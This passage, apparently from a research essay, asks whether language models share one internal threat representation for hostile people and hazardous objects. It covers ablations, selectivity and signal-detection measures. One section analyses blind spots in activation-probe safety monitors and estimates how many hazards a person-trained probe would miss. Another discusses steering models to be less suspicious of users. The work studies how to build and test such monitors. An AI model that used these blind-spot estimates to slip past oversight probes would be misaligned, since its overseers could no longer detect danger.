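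These results don't specifically support a division between people and things. If fear of spiders and fear of heights also have different patterns, then even non-social fears are separate from each other, and a theory that counts separate patterns as modules will need a module for every topic. The social videos were not all about hostile people either, since a Northeastern University news report lists public speaking among the social threats. *Human threat circuits* (Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing hostility, and reports that threats of pain, of an aggressive person and of a predator each produced distinct activity in the amygdala and the hypothalamus. But a predator has aims too, so the most relevant comparison here is between the aggressive person and pain.

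*A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* (2021) offers some support for the general account. The study used brain scans of 67 people looking at frightening pictures to find one pattern, spread over many regions, that predicted how afraid each person felt. It then tested the pattern on two further groups, of 20 and 31 people. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on spiders and heights, because a pattern fitted to many kinds of picture can, like a joint probe, combine several separate signals into one score.

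### Why geometry doesn't reveal the mechanism

Even if an experimenter measured the two threat directions perfectly, they could not tell from the angle between them whether the model has modules, as three simple arrangements show.

Separate mechanisms can produce a shared representation, much as a burglar alarm and a smoke detector can ring the same bell. If one mechanism for people and another for hazards both add to the activation along one direction, the cosine between the two categories' directions is 1 and transfer between the categories is perfect. An experimenter who looked only at that layer would wrongly conclude that the model has a single general process.

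The second arrangement has the opposite geometry. Let x be the activation along a person direction and y the activation along a perpendicular object direction, and let one later component compute

danger rating = x + y

Suppose a single component rates scenes using x, the activation along the person direction, and y, the activation along the object direction. In invented units, a scene with a hostile man has x = 6 and y = 0, a scene with burning oil has x = 0 and y = 6, and both get a rating of 6. Removing the person direction reduces the man's rating to 0 and leaves the oil's at 6, and removing the object direction does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, and the cosine between the directions is 0, but the dissociation shows only that the component has separate inputs. To find the component, the experimenter would have to disable it and see both ratings fall while probes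 on the earlier layer still worked.

In the third arrangement, threatening people and dangerous objects have separate signals and separate ratings, which meet only where the model produces words such as "careful". Steering in the last few layers would then change warnings about both without showing how the model had rated either threat.

Comparing layers helps to tell these arrangements apart. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular in the middle layers and converge later, separate appraisals probably contribute to a common signal. If they start close together and then diverge, the model may first form a general representation of danger, perhaps based on ominous words, and distinguish people from objects later.

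Modularity is also a matter of degree. One way to express it is to compare the damage an intervention does to its own kind of judgement with the damage it does to the other:

selectivity = (own loss − other loss) / (own loss + other loss)

A selectivity of 1 means that only the intended judgement suffers, and 0 means that both suffer equally. In the invented table of ablations, losses on the intended judgements add up to 7.6 points and losses on the others to 0.9, which gives a selectivity of 0.79. Han and colleagues' real figures give 0.60 for disrupting social reasoning and 0.59 for disrupting physical reasoning, although their "other" tasks also included language and formal reasoning. No particular value marks the start of a module. A selectivity of 0.6 between people and things would be impressive if the figure for kitchen and road hazards was 0.1, but not if it was also 0.6.

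### Which pattern supports which architecture

The table combines four kinds of evidence. "Overlap" means the cosine after removing valence and arousal. "Shared circuit" means the connections that the two threat tasks share, excluding those they also share with an unrelated task in the same format.

| Transfer | Overlap | Effect of removing directions | Shared circuit | Architecture it supports |
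|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Either removal impairs both judgements | Large throughout | One general evaluation |
| Near guessing | Near 0 | Each removal impairs its own judgement | Little or none | Two specialised mechanisms |
| Middling | Middling | A common part impairs both, a specific part impairs one | Partial | A common part with specific additions |
| High in later layers only | High in later layers only | Both suffer in later layers, one at a time in earlier ones | Late components only | Separate appraisals with a common signal after them |
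| Near guessing | Near 0 | Each removal impairs its own judgement | Large, including a component that both judgements need | One mechanism with two inputs |
| Better from things to people, even after correcting for noise | Middling | The object direction impairs both, ill will impairs only people | Object circuit mostly inside the person circuit | Person threat built from general danger plus ill will |
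| High | Near 0 | Removing valence impairs both | Any | Shared unpleasantness, so no answer about danger |
| High | High | No removal has an effect | Any | Uninformative: the model may ignore the signal or have a second copy |
| Near guessing | Near 0, with unstable directions | Small, erratic effects | Any | Uninformative: the measurements are too weak |

The second and fifth rows differ only in the circuits, so an experiment that stopped after the ablations could not distinguish two modules from one mechanism with two inputs. The first and fourth rows look the same when measured at a single late layer.

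The sixth row is a mixed pattern that neither account describes well. Someone who means harm is also likely to cause it, so a model might represent hostile people as ordinary dangers that also have bad intentions. Removing its representation of ill will would then leave the model able to identify the man as dangerous, but unable to predict that he will follow Anna into the next room.

Actual results will probably fall between rows. The published studies mostly measured one or two of the columns and compared things other than people and objects, so none of them shows which row fits best.

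### Would a monitor for hostile people notice hazards?

Whether a model represents threatening people and dangerous objects in the same way matters to anyone who uses its activations to watch for danger. The consequences below are predictions, because nobody appears to have tested them on these two kinds of danger.

A monitor is a probe that raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. If it learned from hostile people and the model has separate signals, it should miss most hazardous objects. A common part would help less than the AUROC suggests, because a practical monitor has to keep false alarms rare. In the first worked example, the person probe had an AUROC of about 0.90 on things, from a separation of 1.8 standard deviations. Suppose the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of safe objects, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The share of dangerous objects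 that the monitor catches is then

Φ(1.8 − 2.33) = Φ(−0.53) = 30%

The monitor catches more than 99% of cases involving hostile people, with a separation of 5 and the same false-alarm rate. A developer who tested it only on people would not discover the difference.

The closest published results suggest separation. In the robot study, probes for stated harm missed most physical risks, though the probes' thresholds and word cues may explain much of that failure.

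Adding hazards to a single probe's training data would help, but two probes may work better. The earlier joint probe for two perpendicular signals had a separation of 2.83, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% it would catch 69% of threats of either kind. Two separate probes, each with a separation of 4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, would catch 92% with about the same total false-alarm rate. If the model has only one signal, the second probe would add nothing.

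### Would less suspicion of users mean fewer safety warnings?

Developers sometimes want a model to be less suspicious, for example so that it will explain how to kill a Python process. Training or steering that lowers suspicion should also weaken warnings about frayed cables and gas leaks if the model uses the same signal for threatening people and dangerous objects, but not if it uses separate signals.

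With the earlier cosine of 0.42, steering that subtracts enough of d(person) to lower suspicion by 3 points would also lower the object judgement by roughly 1.3 points on a comparable scale. Subtracting only the person-specific part of d(person) should avoid this, though the subtracted vector would have to be about 10% longer to have the same effect on suspicion. If a later component uses both judgements, however, even this subtraction may weaken warnings about dangerous objects.

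The effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict because it can change many directions at once. A model's suspicion of the person it is talking to may also differ from its judgement of a hostile character in a story, just as Claude has different emotion directions for the two parties in a conversation. The direct test is to train a model on harmless requests that sound harmful until it stops refusing them, then count how often it mentions the danger when a user describes a smell of gas. Training a second copy for as long on unrelated requests shows how much fine-tuning itself changes the warnings.

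Conversely, training a model to give more warnings about household hazards might make it more likely to mistake a locksmith for a burglar.

### Should the two kinds of error rise and fall together?

A general process predicts that a model which gets worse at recognising hostile people will also get worse at recognising hazards. But "worse" can mean two things, and they point to different architectures. A model may lose the ability to tell threats from safe scenes, or it may keep that ability and become more or less willing to call something a threat. Signal detection theory separates these with two quantities:

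sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

bias = −½ × (z(hits) + z(false alarms))

Hits are the share of threatening scenes that the model calls threatening, false alarms are the share of safe scenes that it calls threatening, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. In an invented example, a model starts with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and safety training changes these to 93% and 31%. Sensitivity stays at about 2, while bias moves from 0 to about −0.5. The model now calls scenes threatening more readily without being any better at recognising danger.

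If one process appraises every threat, sensitivity and bias should each change together for people and objects. If separate appraisals feed a common output, bias should still change together, but sensitivity to one kind of threat could fall without the other. If the two mechanisms are fully separate, all four measures (sensitivity and bias for each kind of threat) could vary independently.

To test whether a model uses one mechanism for both threatening people and dangerous objects, an experimenter could make 20 or 30 versions of it, by compressing the weights to different degrees or fine-tuning on different material, and check whether changes in sensitivity to one are correlated with changes in sensitivity to the other. Heavy compression harms almost everything a model does, so the two sensitivities will be correlated even if the mechanisms are separate. The correlation is therefore evidence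 of a shared mechanism only if it remains after controlling for sensitivity on an unrelated judgement, such as whether a scene is indoors. The experimenter should also compare it with the correlation between sensitivity to kitchen hazards and sensitivity to road hazards.
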